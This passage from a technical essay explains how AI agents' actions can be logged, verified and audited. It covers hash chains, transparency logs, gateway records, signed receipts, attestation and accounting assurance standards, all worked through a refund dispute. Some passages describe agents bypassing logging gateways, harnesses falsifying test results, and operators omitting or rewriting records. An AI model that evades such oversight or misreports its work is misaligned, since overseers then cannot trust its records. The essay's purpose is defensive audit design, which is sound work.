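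A log's operator can deceive outsiders who hold checkpoints by showing them different versions of the log. Suppose the retailer keeps one log in which the manager approved the €900 refund and another in which nobody did. It shows the first to the seller and the second to its bank, and sends each regular checkpoints from the matching log. All the inclusion and consistency proofs will work, because each log is consistent with its own past. Engineers call this equivocation, or a split view, and neither reader can detect it alone. The seller and the bank have to compare checkpoints, or the retailer has to publish each checkpoint in one place where everyone sees the same value. Crosby and Wallach suggest a newspaper as one such place.

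### Certificate Transparency

Public transparency logs combine most of these mechanisms, and one of them, Certificate Transparency, already runs at a very large scale. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate issued by a certification authority. If an authority issues a certificate for a site to the wrong person, that person may be able to impersonate the site. Certificate Transparency records certificates in public, append-only Merkle trees so that site owners can look for ones they did not request.

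An authority submits a certificate to a log, and the log returns a signed timestamp, which serves as a promise to include the certificate. Anyone can later ask for an inclusion proof, and failure to produce one is evidence that the log has misbehaved. Browsers are meant to reject unlogged certificates, which gives authorities a strong reason to submit them. Laurie and colleagues describe version 2.0 of the protocol, which is an experimental specification and not an internet standard.

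Aas (2025) announced in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* that Let's Encrypt, a large certification authority, would stop writing to its first-generation logs in November 2025 and shut them down in February 2026. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* lists two production logs that use a newer, simpler design called Static CT. The first log of this type costs about $10,000 a year to run, according to the security publisher Feisty Duck, which is a modest expense for an organisation.

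A public log is of little use if nobody reads it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that belongs to the network company Cloudflare. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) acknowledges that the company learned of them from outside reports. Akamai, a competitor, blames Cloudflare's reliance on manual reviews of the logs. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had exploited the certificates.

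Split views are a weakness here too. Laurie and colleagues concede that a misbehaving log can show different versions to different users, so users must treat each log as a trusted third party. They leave the remedy to other work.

Certificate Transparency is a weaker precedent for agents than it may seem. An authority gains little by keeping a certificate out of the logs, because browsers would reject it and it would be nearly useless. But a retailer can leave an agent's refund or email out of the log and it will still take effect, unless the payment system or mail server requires proof of logging first. Agent logs also contain private data, so an operator would normally publish only hashes, and outsiders could not search the entries for suspicious ones as they can with certificates.

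The mechanisms differ in how much trust they still require:

| Mechanism | What it can reveal | Whom a reader must trust | What survives a break-in at the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append-only storage | Nothing by itself, since it blocks changes | Whoever runs the storage | Everything already stored |
| Hash chain alone | Changes by someone who does not recompute the hashes | The operator | Nothing certain |
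| Signatures | Changes by anyone without the key | The key's holder | Signed hashes that outsiders already hold |
| Forward integrity | Changes to entries from before the break-in | The logging machine until the break-in, and the machine that holds the first key | The ability to check earlier entries, if the intruder has not deleted them |
| Timestamps | Backdating | The timestamping authority | Stamps that outsiders hold |
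| Merkle tree with outside checkpoints | Any change to entries before the latest checkpoint | At least one honest holder who checks | Checkpoints, and proofs if someone has a copy of the entries |
| Public transparency log | The same, plus split views if readers compare roots | Enough independent readers | Copies of the log that readers have made |

### Agent logs in 2026

Agent developers have mostly reused these mechanisms with few changes. The EU AI Act requires none of them, as Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) note in *Agent Flight Recorder*, so the choice is usually the operator's.

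*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard format for agent logs. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force. Under the Task Force's rules, people should cite such drafts only as work in progress. The current version is dated 19 August 2026 and expires in February 2027. It still gives August 2026 as the start of the EU's logging duties, which the EU has since postponed.

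The proposed format groups records into sessions. Every record after the first in a session contains the hash of the one before:

prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N-1))))

JCS formats the same data in exactly the same way every time, because a stray space would change the hash. "Hex" means that the hash is written in letters and digits. At the end of a session, the software writes a closing record with a combined hash of the whole session. Signatures and outside timestamps are optional, although the draft recommends timestamps for agents whose identities have been more strongly verified. It also recommends storing the session hash in a separate append-only system.

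A log can therefore follow the format and still have no outside checkpoint. The retailer can then rewrite a session from beginning to end. It can also delete a whole session without breaking a link, because the first record of each session contains no previous hash.

The draft's treatment of personal data gives the operator another way to hide a record. When privacy law requires deletion, the operator replaces the record with a "tombstone" that keeps the original hash, and software that checks the chain accepts the break. The retailer could remove the record of the unapproved refund this way and give privacy as the reason. The seller would see the stated reason and date of the deletion, but not what the record had contained. The format also stores hashes of a tool's arguments and results in place of the originals. This limits what a leaked log reveals, but nobody can reconstruct a refund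 unless the operator keeps the originals elsewhere.

One of the draft's better ideas is to record certain decisions before the agent acts. It requires this for refusals, because a refusal entered afterwards does not prove that anything stopped the action. For high-risk systems, it also requires this for any action that changes something outside the agent. A hash chain cannot show whether an operator followed this rule, because it fixes the order of the records but not when anyone wrote them relative to the events. In the draft's own example, a record of a sanctions check is labelled as written before the check ran, yet it states that the check took 145 milliseconds. In a real log, only an outside timestamp or another system's record could expose such a false label.

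Agent Flight Recorder goes further by making outside checkpoints part of its full design. It is a research prototype of about 1,500 lines of code. For each action it records eight kinds of information, including the proposed tool call, any policy check or human approval, what ran and what changed. It chains the events, groups every hundred or so into a Merkle tree, and links the groups:

R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t-1})

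M_t is the Merkle root of group t, R_t is the value the system publishes, and ‖ means joining the two inputs. The recorder posts R_t to a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls, so the retailer and the seller don't need to agree in advance on someone to hold the checkpoints. The events stay private. Each is encrypted with its own key, so the retailer can decrypt three for an auditor without revealing the other 997.

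Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design on a simulated log of 10,000 events. They edited, deleted, reordered or forked events at ten positions. The hash chain alone detected nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing only those at the end of the log, and it detected none of the forks. Adding Merkle trees detected every edit and deletion, and adding the blockchain checkpoints detected every fork. These results imply that the simulated attacker did not recompute the later hashes, because doing so would have defeated the chain at every position.

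The full system needs little time or storage per event. It took a median of 47.6 microseconds, compared with 20.3 for plain logging, and used 512 bytes, compared with 272. The cost of checkpoints depends on the blockchain and on how much recent history the operator is willing to leave unprotected. The figures below are for 100,000 events at one per second. Bindschaedler and colleagues projected them from assumed prices and measurements on a test network.

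| Events per checkpoint | Time open to rewriting | Cost on Ethereum's main chain | Cost on a cheaper secondary chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

A blockchain is probably unnecessary for most operators. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a hash chain with write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a timestamping authority or a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler if both sides already trust one. They did not measure those alternatives. They also note that an operator can delay its checkpoints, so someone has to watch for late ones.

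*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, an open-source program for people who run agents on their own computers. It uses the same tree structure as Certificate Transparency, takes about 1.3 milliseconds to record a typical action, and produces a 448-byte proof for a log of 10,000 entries. It does not protect against someone with full control of the computer, usually the log's owner, so the log is adequate for checking on an agent but does little to convince a stranger. PunkGo also leaves no entry when it blocks an agent from acting outside its permissions, so an investigator could not see repeated attempts.

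Halo-record, the tool in Zorz's article, is a small package that writes a hash-chained log from inside an agent. Its developer, Brian Kuan, says vendors adopt it "because it closes deals", since customers can check the file themselves. Customers still need an outside witness to rule out a rewritten chain, and Kuan plans to fund the project by selling that service. He says the current users are mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out.

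### What happens before an entry is written

Frequent outside checkpoints prevent the retailer from waiting for a complaint before falsifying its log. It would have to falsify the approval within minutes of the refund, before knowing whether the seller would object, which makes opportunistic lying much harder. Checkpoints do not stop a retailer from planning a false entry in advance, or a bug in the harness from dropping entries.

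Supporters of tamper-evident logs acknowledge that these logs do not prove that entries are true or complete. Schneier and Kelsey write that no security measure can protect entries made after an attacker takes control of the machine, which will then record whatever the attacker wants. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals because their recorder does not capture actions that bypass it. PunkGo checks that a reported result has the right format but not that the result exists. When Dai and colleagues made a harness write false records, its own hash still verified.

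Special hardware might narrow the gap. Some processors can sign a statement identifying the software they are running. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest, but have not built, a system that uses this to prove that an unmodified program handled the agent's tool calls. An operator could not quietly switch off logging in that program, but an agent with another route to the payment system could still avoid the recorder.

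Zhao proves that an examiner cannot conclude from signed entries and their checkpoint alone that the agent always complied. If the operator leaves out an action that broke the policy, the signed entries and the checkpoint do not change, and both still verify. They can still count against the operator, as the entries for the press email sent without a grant did in Zhao's case.

The retailer's log would have no entry for the €900 refund if the harness had skipped it, and a misleading one if the harness had written "approved by: manager" at the time of payment. In either case, the hashes would match, the signatures would be valid, and the seller's checkpoint would agree with the log.

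## Records kept by a second party

The payment company that moved the seller's €900 has its own record of the refund, separate from the log written by the retailer's harness. If the seller can obtain that record, they can find the refund even if the log omits it. But the payment company took no part in the approval, so it probably cannot tell the seller whether a manager agreed. An authorization server could hold that information, if the retailer's approvals go through one.

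The case for second-party records is that "what makes a record evidence is who writes it," as Dai and colleagues put it. They argue that hash chains and careful readers share a weakness, since both rely on the harness's own account. But a harness has to call a model and act on an outside system to get anything done, and another party can keep a record at both points. An examiner can then compare the accounts and look for events that appear in only one. In tests by Dai and colleagues, this exposed nearly all the alterations they had made to agents' records.

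*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) traces the idea of a second party's record to Mesopotamian contracts of around 3000 BCE. Named witnesses marked these contracts with their own seals. A second record matters most for entries that help whoever wrote them. If the retailer's own log showed that nobody approved the refund, the seller would hardly need a second record, because the entry would count against the retailer.

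Whether a record is independent depends on whose conduct is in question. If the retailer rents its agent from a vendor, and the vendor runs the harness, a log from the retailer's own gateway is an independent record of what the agent did. The same log is not independent in the seller's dispute with the retailer, because the retailer is the accused party.

### Six possible second writers

| Source of the record | What it can show | What it misses | Whom the examiner must trust |
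|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Each call routed through it, its arguments, and the decision to allow or refuse it | Calls by other routes, and often whether an allowed call ran | Whoever runs the gateway, often the agent's operator |
| Receiving service | The request as it arrived and what the service did | Why the agent acted, who approved, and calls to other services | The service |
| Authorization server | Who granted which permission, and when | Whether the agent used the permission, and access by other credentials | Whoever runs the server |
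| Model provider's stored copy | Everything the harness sent to the model, and every reply | Whether the harness ran a proposed call, and anything it did without the model | The provider |
| Operating-system observer | Programs started, files changed, connections opened | The purpose of an action and its effect on other computers | Whoever administers the machine |
| End state | What was different afterwards, such as an account balance | The order of events, their cause, and changes that someone reversed | Whoever runs the system that holds the data |

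A gateway is the most popular choice, partly because it can also block actions. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) places one between agents and all their tool servers. It checks each call's arguments as well as the tool's name, because a permitted tool can do harm with the wrong argument, for example by scaling a running service down to zero copies. Engineers can also attach a recorder to the harness. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) distinguishes hooks, which receive the events the harness is set up to emit, from a proxy on the network path, which does not depend on the harness to emit events. The paper notes that either one records only the calls that reach it.

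Gateways also record decisions, which are easy to mistake for actions. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a decision service that saves each decision in a hash chain before it answers. Over 70 runs and 155,946 requests, Shaw crashed, froze and slowed the service and the systems it depends on. Every decision that reached a client had a record. But the chain also held decisions for 287 requests that never got an answer, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the client's two-second deadline. So an "allow" entry for the €900 refund would show that the gateway permitted it, but the examiner would need the payment company's record to know that the money moved.

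That record comes from closer to the event. Kühlewind and Birkholz expect each service to log requests as it observed them, whatever the agent reported. The payment company also has less reason than the retailer to lie about the refund, although it may have reason to if the dispute is over a payment it processed wrongly.

An authorization server is the best source for approvals, but only where agents have to use it. Kieran Sweeney, an engineer who replied to Kühlewind and Birkholz on a mailing list, asked for guidance on chains in which some steps use cookies, API keys or custom session tokens. If the retailer's harness holds an ordinary API key for the payment company, it can make a refund without asking the server for a grant. The server's record would not include that refund, even if the server was working correctly.

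The model provider's copy is useful because the operator cannot edit it. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from one set of runs, and every copy matched their own outside record byte for byte. This check works only if the provider keeps copies and will release them. A company that hosts its own model is its own provider, so its copy would not be independent.

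A harness can also give the model false information. In one experiment, Dai and colleagues changed a failing test result to a passing one before it reached either the model or the log, so the record of model traffic contained the same false result. Their record of processes still held the test program's exit code, a number that signals success or failure. In the refund case, the provider's copy might show that the harness reported a manager's approval to the model, even if no one had approved.

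Operating-system observers collect this lower-level evidence. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes one that hooks system calls, the requests programs make to open files, start other programs or use the network. It passes the results to a separate verifier, which keeps a tamper-evident ledger. Zhang objects that system calls do not reveal what an agent's action meant. For example, an encrypted connection to the payment company looks much the same whether the refund is €9 or €900.

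The end state, such as the flight reservation in the airline's database, is often the easiest evidence to obtain and the hardest to fake, but it shows little about how the result came about. When Dai and colleagues gave AI models only the final code from a programming task, the models identified the fault that the agent had worked on in at most 17% of runs. With the harness's record, they identified it in 74% to 91%. A second record is therefore a poor replacement for a detailed log, even when the log's author has an interest in the outcome.

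### Receipts signed by the receiving service

Most services keep records for their own use, so an examiner has to request them and trust that nobody has edited them since. Figuera proposes that services issue a signed receipt for every call an agent makes. Figuera bases the proposal on Apple's Find My network, in which strangers' iPhones report a lost tag's location in a form only the tag's owner can decrypt.

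Figuera's protocol, Sello, protects an agent's owner from whoever operates the agent. With the retailer as owner and the vendor as operator, it works like this:

1. The retailer creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one. The issuer of the agent's authorization token includes the public key in the token and signs the token.
2. The agent presents the token when it asks the payment company for a refund. The company checks the issuer's signature and takes the retailer's public key from the token.
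3. The company makes the refund or refuses it.
4. It writes a receipt containing an identifier for the agent, the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the request and the response.
5. It encrypts the receipt with the retailer's public key and signs the encrypted package with its own private key.
6. It submits the package to a public transparency log, which returns an inclusion proof.
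7. The retailer later hashes the token and asks the log for every package labelled with that hash. It checks the inclusion proofs and the company's signatures, then decrypts the receipts.

In short:

receipt = Sign_company(Encrypt_retailer(content))

The vendor cannot forge a receipt because it does not have the payment company's signing key. It cannot redirect receipts to a different reader either, because replacing the retailer's public key would invalidate the issuer's signature on the token. The log's operator stores the packages but cannot read their contents.

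Each package still leaks some information because its readable label identifies the service, the log and the hash of the token. An outsider could therefore count how often a particular token was used at the payment company. Anyone who obtains the token can find all of its receipts but cannot decrypt them. Figuera mentions techniques for searching a log without revealing the search term, but they would add significant overhead.

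Hashing the request protects privacy and keeps receipts small, at 467 bytes each, but it leaves the refund amount out of the standard receipt. The retailer needs the original request to match against the hash, and the vendor may have the only copy. The payment company could avoid this problem by putting the amount in an optional field.

On a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28. These figures come from a simulated log and exclude the time to send a receipt to a real log. Figuera suggests that services submit receipts in the background so that agents don't have to wait. A crash after the refund but before the submission could then lose the receipt. Shaw demonstrated a similar problem by letting a database confirm entries before it had saved them to disk. Crashes in five runs erased seven decisions that clients had already received, and every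 hash chain still passed verification.

Sello does handle stolen signing keys well. A thief could put any date on a forged receipt, so the protocol uses the time at which the log accepted it. Once the payment company revokes a key, owners reject any receipt signed with it that the log accepts from then on. Forgeries that the log accepted between the theft and the revocation still pass.

A log can also withhold receipts. If it holds twenty and returns only ten, all ten will verify and the retailer will have no sign that the others exist. The retailer could download and search the entire log, or ask services to send receipts to several logs. A log could also sign a statement that its search results are complete, but Sello does not yet support this.

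None of this helps the seller directly, because only the retailer can decrypt the receipts. Figuera suggests encrypting each receipt for a regulator as well, and the same method could include the seller. Otherwise, the seller depends on the retailer to disclose the receipts, and the retailer could say it had lost its key.

### Hardware attestation

An outsider might accept the retailer's own log if they could be certain which software wrote it. Hardware attestation offers some of that certainty. The manufacturer builds a secret key into a processor, and the processor computes a hash of a protected program's code when the program starts. A remote verifier sends a random number, and the processor signs the number and the hash together. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with the hash of an inspected version of the program. The random number stops the operator from replaying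 an old answer.

Kühlewind and Birkholz propose attaching such evidence to individual records, to show what software was running and how it was configured when the agent acted. They use "attestation" broadly enough to include an agent signing its own statements, which adds nothing to the ordinary signatures described earlier. Where an operator has no hardware evidence, they suggest recording its absence.

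Attestation cannot show that an action was proper. An unmodified harness will still pass on an improper refund if the model misread the customer's message or followed an instruction hidden in it. The processor's signature also does not show that a manager read the request before approving it. An examiner also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever inspected the code.

A record kept by a second party is most useful against a dishonest administrator. Such an administrator can defeat PunkGo, the recorder for people's own computers. Zhang proposes running PunkGo in protected hardware and publishing its roots elsewhere, but has left both for future work.

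### Auditing delegation between agents

Responsibility is harder to assign when agents pass work to each other. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Without linked records, the user cannot tell which agent made the mistake or whom to ask for a refund.

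The records that participants keep under their architecture fall into four types:

- Interaction records cover what the user asked for, approved or refused.
- Action records cover calls to tools and services, at the point where they took effect.
- Delegation records name who passed authority to whom, for what, and until when.
- Authorization transition records cover changes in permission, such as an approval that lets an agent edit a calendar it could previously only read.

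An "audit context" travels with each request so that auditors can link the records. It includes an identifier for the whole task, a reference to the preceding event and a list of the parties involved so far. Companies could put it in the access token or in the headers of a web request. In the flight example, an auditor could start from the airline's record of the sale and work back through the delegation records to find where the instruction to buy a cheap ticket disappeared. The auditor could also see what each agent was allowed to do at the time by reading the permission changes in order.

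The services that store and sign records should be independent of the agent, because an agent's records about itself cannot settle a dispute with an outsider. But the latest draft, from September 2026, adds a cheaper option in which each agent has its own store and sends its records to the agent it is dealing with. Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that this requires more trust in the agents' operators. The booking agency would at least have a copy that the user's agent could not later change.

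The proposal is at an early stage. It first appeared in May 2026 as *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, and the September version dropped "AI" from the title to cover other automated systems. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, requested a session to form a working group on the subject from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which declined on 6 July. The field names in the draft's examples are placeholders, and the detailed specifications are so far only listed as proposed work.

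### The cost of checking actions before they run

Every call has to wait for a gateway that can block actions. Nian and colleagues reported a median of 8.3 milliseconds for Aegis over 1,000 consecutive calls. About 5% of the calls took longer than 14.7 milliseconds, and 1% took longer than 23.1.

Aegis raised false alarms on six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), which were simple ones such as database reads and text processing. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day would trigger about twelve false alarms daily, and someone would have to review them or accept the lost work. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks that the researchers selected, but that is a small test. A checker that missed one attack in twenty would still have about a 9% chance of blocking all 48. The researchers call for independent replication.

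Results from other groups suggest that the delay depends mostly on what the gateway does. *AgentTrust* (2026) reports a delay in the low single-digit milliseconds for a check that uses only rules. *Governed MCP* (2026) separates the delay from applying rules from the delay from asking a language model to judge the call. The systems ran on different machines, so only the large differences in this table mean much.

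| System | Work done before the action | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Governed MCP, rules only | Rule checks and a hashed log entry inside the operating system | 11.3 microseconds |
| Aegis | Rule checks and a network round trip | 8.3 milliseconds (median) |
| Shaw's decision service | Rule checks, and a record saved to a database before the answer | 28 milliseconds (median at 20 decisions a second) |
| Governed MCP, full check | Rule checks plus a language model's judgment | About 358 milliseconds |

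Even the longest of these delays is shorter than a model typically takes to respond, so capacity may be a bigger problem. In Shaw's tests, saving the record took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load. Each entry in a customer's chain has to wait for the one before it, which limited one chain to a median of 58.5 decisions a second with acceptable delays. Those tests ran on a laptop, so a company's servers might do better.

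The operator also has to decide whether a gateway that cannot save a record should "fail closed" and refuse the call, or "fail open" and let the call run with a marker that shows the gap. In Shaw's crash tests, no call set to fail closed ran without a recorded permission. But the product fails open by default. Failing closed can also stop a business from working. When Shaw slowed the database by a tenth of a second per exchange, the service answered only 173 of 1,415 requests from the agent role set to fail closed. A retailer might accept that disruption for €900 refunds but let the agent look up opening hours even when the gateway cannot save a record.

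### Objections and replies

The agent may bypass the gateway that keeps the record. If it finds a payment key in a file and issues a refund directly through the payment company, the gateway's record will omit the refund but still look complete. Engineers can close the other routes. Dai and colleagues confined 84 runs to a network whose only exit was their logging proxy, and no outside connection succeeded. The retailer could also store its payment credentials only in the gateway. Both measures are easier in a sandbox with short coding tasks than in a company with dozens of connected systems.

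Receipts do not depend on a fixed route, but they cover only the services that issue them. Figuera accepts that an empty log could mean an agent did nothing or acted somewhere else. One proposed remedy would have certain services send regular receipts even when the agent has not called them, so that a gap would reveal interference. The operator might block those receipts too, and Figuera has not built this remedy.

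Another weakness is that one company often owns both records. A retailer that runs the harness and the gateway can change both to match. Dai and colleagues concede that their ledger is then only a consistency check, unless someone else, such as the model provider, holds a copy. The check can still catch a buggy harness or an agent that misreports its work, which are the more likely problems at an honest company. Outside checkpoints can also protect the gateway's log.

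Two separate companies can also collude. Figuera assumes that at least one service the agent calls is honest, and suggests comparing receipts from several services. This works well for a refund that leaves traces at a payment company, a bank and an accounting service, since the retailer would need help from all three, but poorly for an action that involves only one service.

Services may decline to issue receipts. By Figuera's account, no service had adopted Sello in 2026, and none had a reason to. Regulators could require receipts, payment networks could refuse to settle transactions without them, or customers could pay more for services that provide them. The EU AI Act does little to help so far, because a payment company that an agent happens to call is usually neither the provider nor the deployer of a high-risk system. A better answer is for examiners to start without receipts, using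 the records that banks, payment companies and mail services already keep for their own purposes. Examiners have to trust these companies not to have edited the records, but the companies usually have little stake in a dispute between a retailer and a seller.

Each additional record is another copy of someone's private information. A model provider's copy may include whole customer conversations. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that even a log of hashes reveals that an interaction took place and when, and that shared identifiers let services track a user's activity across companies. They suggest keeping the content elsewhere, encrypting identifiers so that only particular auditors can read them, and giving each service a different identifier for the same task. A company could also replace the list of earlier participants with a meaningless code before a request leaves its network. To connect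 the records, an auditor would then need the key to the codes from that company, which may itself be under audit.

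## Assurance as auditors practise it: testing a stated claim

Suppose the seller obtains every record of the €900 refund, and all the records agree. At 9:00 a manager gave the agent permission to make refunds of up to €1,000 each for the rest of the day. The agent made the refund at 14:10, and the payment company recorded it. The contract requires a manager to approve any refund over €100. The retailer complied if the morning's permission counts as approval, but not if the manager had to approve this particular refund. More records would not settle the question, because the two companies disagree about what counts as approval.

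People who hold that only tested claims count are thinking of cases like this. A record can show that money moved, but nobody can conclude from it that the retailer complied until someone states the rule, which refunds it covers and what counts as meeting it. ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors, gives the example of an AI assistant that correctly answers an employee's question about executive pay, although the employee had no right to see the data. A log of the question and answer might be enough to check the assistant's accuracy, but not to check access to pay data, because it doesn't show which data the assistant retrieved or whether a permission check ran.

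Logs can be useful even without a stated claim, because engineers often notice a problem in a log before anyone has thought of a rule against it. But reporting the problem as a breach still requires someone to state what the agent should have done.

### What an assurance engagement involves

Accountants have an established procedure for testing claims that are not financial statements, such as a company's sustainability report or its compliance with a law. The international standard is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). An engagement has at least three parties. In the refund dispute, the retailer would be responsible for the agent's conduct, an outside examiner would test that conduct, and the sellers would be the intended users of the result.

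Before accepting the work, the examiner must check, among other preconditions, that the criteria suit the purpose. The IAASB lists five characteristics of suitable criteria, and a rule about refunds could lack any of them.

| Characteristic | What it means | A refund rule that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The result helps users make decisions | The rule counts how many refunds managers approved, but sellers care about the amounts |
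| Completeness | The criteria leave out nothing likely to affect those decisions | The rule covers refunds but not the discounts that the agent grants at a seller's expense |
| Reliability | Different examiners would reach reasonably consistent results | A manager must give each refund "proper consideration" |
| Neutrality | The result is free from bias | The rule exempts the week when the approval system was down |
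| Understandability | Users can understand the result | The rule refers to permission codes that only the retailer's engineers know |

The same subject may have several good criteria. To measure customer satisfaction, one company might count the complaints it resolved to the customer's satisfaction, and another might count repeat purchases over three months. Either can work, but users need to know which one the examiner applied.

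Before accepting the work, the examiner must also expect to be able to obtain the evidence. That may be impossible if a retention policy has already destroyed the logs or the system never recorded approvals. If the retailer's own terms would prevent the examiner from reaching a conclusion, the examiner must decline the work unless the law requires it. Checking for evidence first is useful for agents too, because a firm that checked which records it could produce before advertising a safeguard would probably advertise a more modest one.

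Independence means both being free of influence and appearing so to others. The ethics code behind the standard covers shareholdings in the client, fees that depend on the outcome, recent work for the client and long association with it. An examiner who had helped design the retailer's approval system would be reviewing their own work. These rules do not remove every pressure, since the retailer may well choose and pay the examiner.

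Many accountants would need help to read an agent's logs. They may use an outside expert, provided they assess the expert's competence and objectivity and keep sole responsibility for the conclusion. The IAASB (2026) has amended its rules on such experts for assurance engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

ISAE 3000 offers two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the examiner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states positively that the retailer followed its refund rule in all material respects. For limited assurance, the examiner does less work and reports only that nothing came to light to suggest a material breach. Limited assurance might involve interviewing staff and comparing monthly totals. Reasonable assurance would probably also involve testing the approval system and obtaining records from outside the retailer. The report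 on a limited engagement must state that the assurance is substantially lower than in a reasonable one. An examiner may not switch from reasonable to limited assurance merely because the evidence for reasonable assurance is missing.

Even reasonable assurance is not certainty, because examiners test selectively, use judgment and mostly work with evidence that is persuasive but not conclusive. When they cannot get enough evidence, they must qualify the conclusion ("except for" the affected part), decline to give one, or withdraw from the engagement.

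### How auditors treat a client's own records

Financial auditors have always worked with records their clients wrote. They begin by separating occurrence from completeness. FRC's *ISA (UK) 315* (2020), the British version of the international standard, defines occurrence to mean that the recorded events happened and that they belong to the company under audit. The second part matters for an agent that shares an account, because an email in its log may be genuine but sent by someone else.

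Auditors test occurrence and completeness in opposite directions. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, explains this with a sales ledger. To test occurrence, an auditor picks entries in the ledger and traces them back to invoices, dispatch notes and customer orders. To test completeness, the auditor starts with the orders and traces them forward to the ledger.

Suppose the payment company processed 412 refunds in March and the retailer's log holds 410. An examiner who picks fifty entries from the log and finds all fifty at the payment company has good evidence that logged refunds happened. But the examiner could check all 410 this way and never discover the missing two. To find those, reconciliation also includes a check in the other direction, from the payment company's list to the log.

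Auditors also write to banks and customers to confirm items in a client's accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for audits of US public companies, covers these requests in *AS 2310*. The auditor chooses the items and exchanges the request and reply directly with the bank or customer. If the reply goes to the client, the auditor has to ask for it again. A request may state a figure for the recipient to confirm or leave a blank to fill in. Blank forms can give better evidence, but fewer people answer them. Some requests ask for a reply only if the recipient disagrees, and the PCAOB does not accept silence as enough evidence by itself.

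These rules are easy to apply to agents. An examiner should ask the payment company to list all the retailer's refunds in March, rather than to confirm the retailer's own list. If the retailer emails its sellers asking whether they object to any refunds and nobody replies, that proves very little.

PCAOB's *AS 1105* requires an auditor who uses information produced by the company to test whether it is accurate and complete, or to test the company's controls over its accuracy and completeness. The auditor must also consider whether the information is detailed enough for the purpose. Collecting more evidence of the same type, such as a longer log, does not make up for poor quality. Asking the company's staff does not provide enough evidence on its own.

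A newer paragraph of AS 1105 covers electronic information that a company received from an outside source and gave to the auditor. The auditor must find out where the information came from and how the company handled it, then either test it for changes or test the controls over it. This requirement applies to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). A payment company's statement that the retailer downloaded and forwarded is therefore weaker evidence than the same statement sent directly to the examiner.

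*Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024) lists testing the accuracy and completeness of company-produced information among the common areas of deficiency in PCAOB's 2021 and 2022 inspections of audit firms.

A system log is information produced by the company. The retailer decided what the harness records, runs the software that writes the entries, and exports the file for the examiner. Mistakes can enter at each stage. For example, an export with the wrong time zone could drop the last hour of the month. AS 1105 covers audits of financial statements and the controls behind them, so it would not bind someone testing a claim about emails, but the reasons for the rule apply just as well to that person.

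Auditors already work with records that exist only inside a client's systems. The FRC gives the example of a telecommunications company, whose calls leave nothing for an auditor to observe. Auditors there typically test extensively the controls that capture each call and record it in the billing system. An examiner could test an agent similarly by having it send a hundred test emails and checking that each one reaches the log. This would show that logging works on the normal route, but it would not rule out the agent having another route.

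### What a SOC 2 report adds

A company that rents an agent from a vendor may receive a SOC 2 report instead of logs. This is an accountant's report on the vendor's controls, which are the procedures and settings it uses to protect and run its service. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria. In an example on Cloud Security Alliance's *Industry Leadership* page, the auditor examines whether the vendor has described its system fairly and whether the controls in that description were suitably designed and worked effectively. A Type 2 report covers a period of time, according to Linford & Co's *SOC 2 Type 2 Reports*.

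Such a report can help an examiner who has to rely on the vendor's log. If an independent auditor found that only two administrators could alter the log throughout the period, the examiner has some reason to trust the entries.

A SOC 2 auditor gives an opinion on controls, not on each action the agent took. An approval control may work well in general and still miss one email. The auditor also tests the controls the vendor has described, which may not include any over the agent's approvals. Linford & Co's *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* lists five categories of criteria, of which only security is compulsory. A vendor can leave out "processing integrity", which covers whether a system processes things completely, accurately and with authorization. The vendor could then receive a clean report even though no auditor had checked whether the agent acted within its permissions.

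Buyers should also check that an auditor was involved. Linford & Co, an accounting firm, describes a vendor that wrote its own "SOC 2" with a system description, a list of controls and a management statement, but no auditor's opinion.

The AICPA has proposed new criteria for SOC 2 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). It has also proposed changes to how vendors describe their systems, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026).

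In October the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company announced a certification for AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reports that the two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from such systems. Business risk is much broader than whether one agent followed one policy in March, so a buyer who wants to know that would still have to ask separately.

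### Auditable claims

Zhao adapts the preconditions of an assurance engagement to claims about agents. A claim is auditable when somebody has specified four things:

1. The policy and its version, which serve as the criteria.
2. The actions and the period that the claim covers.
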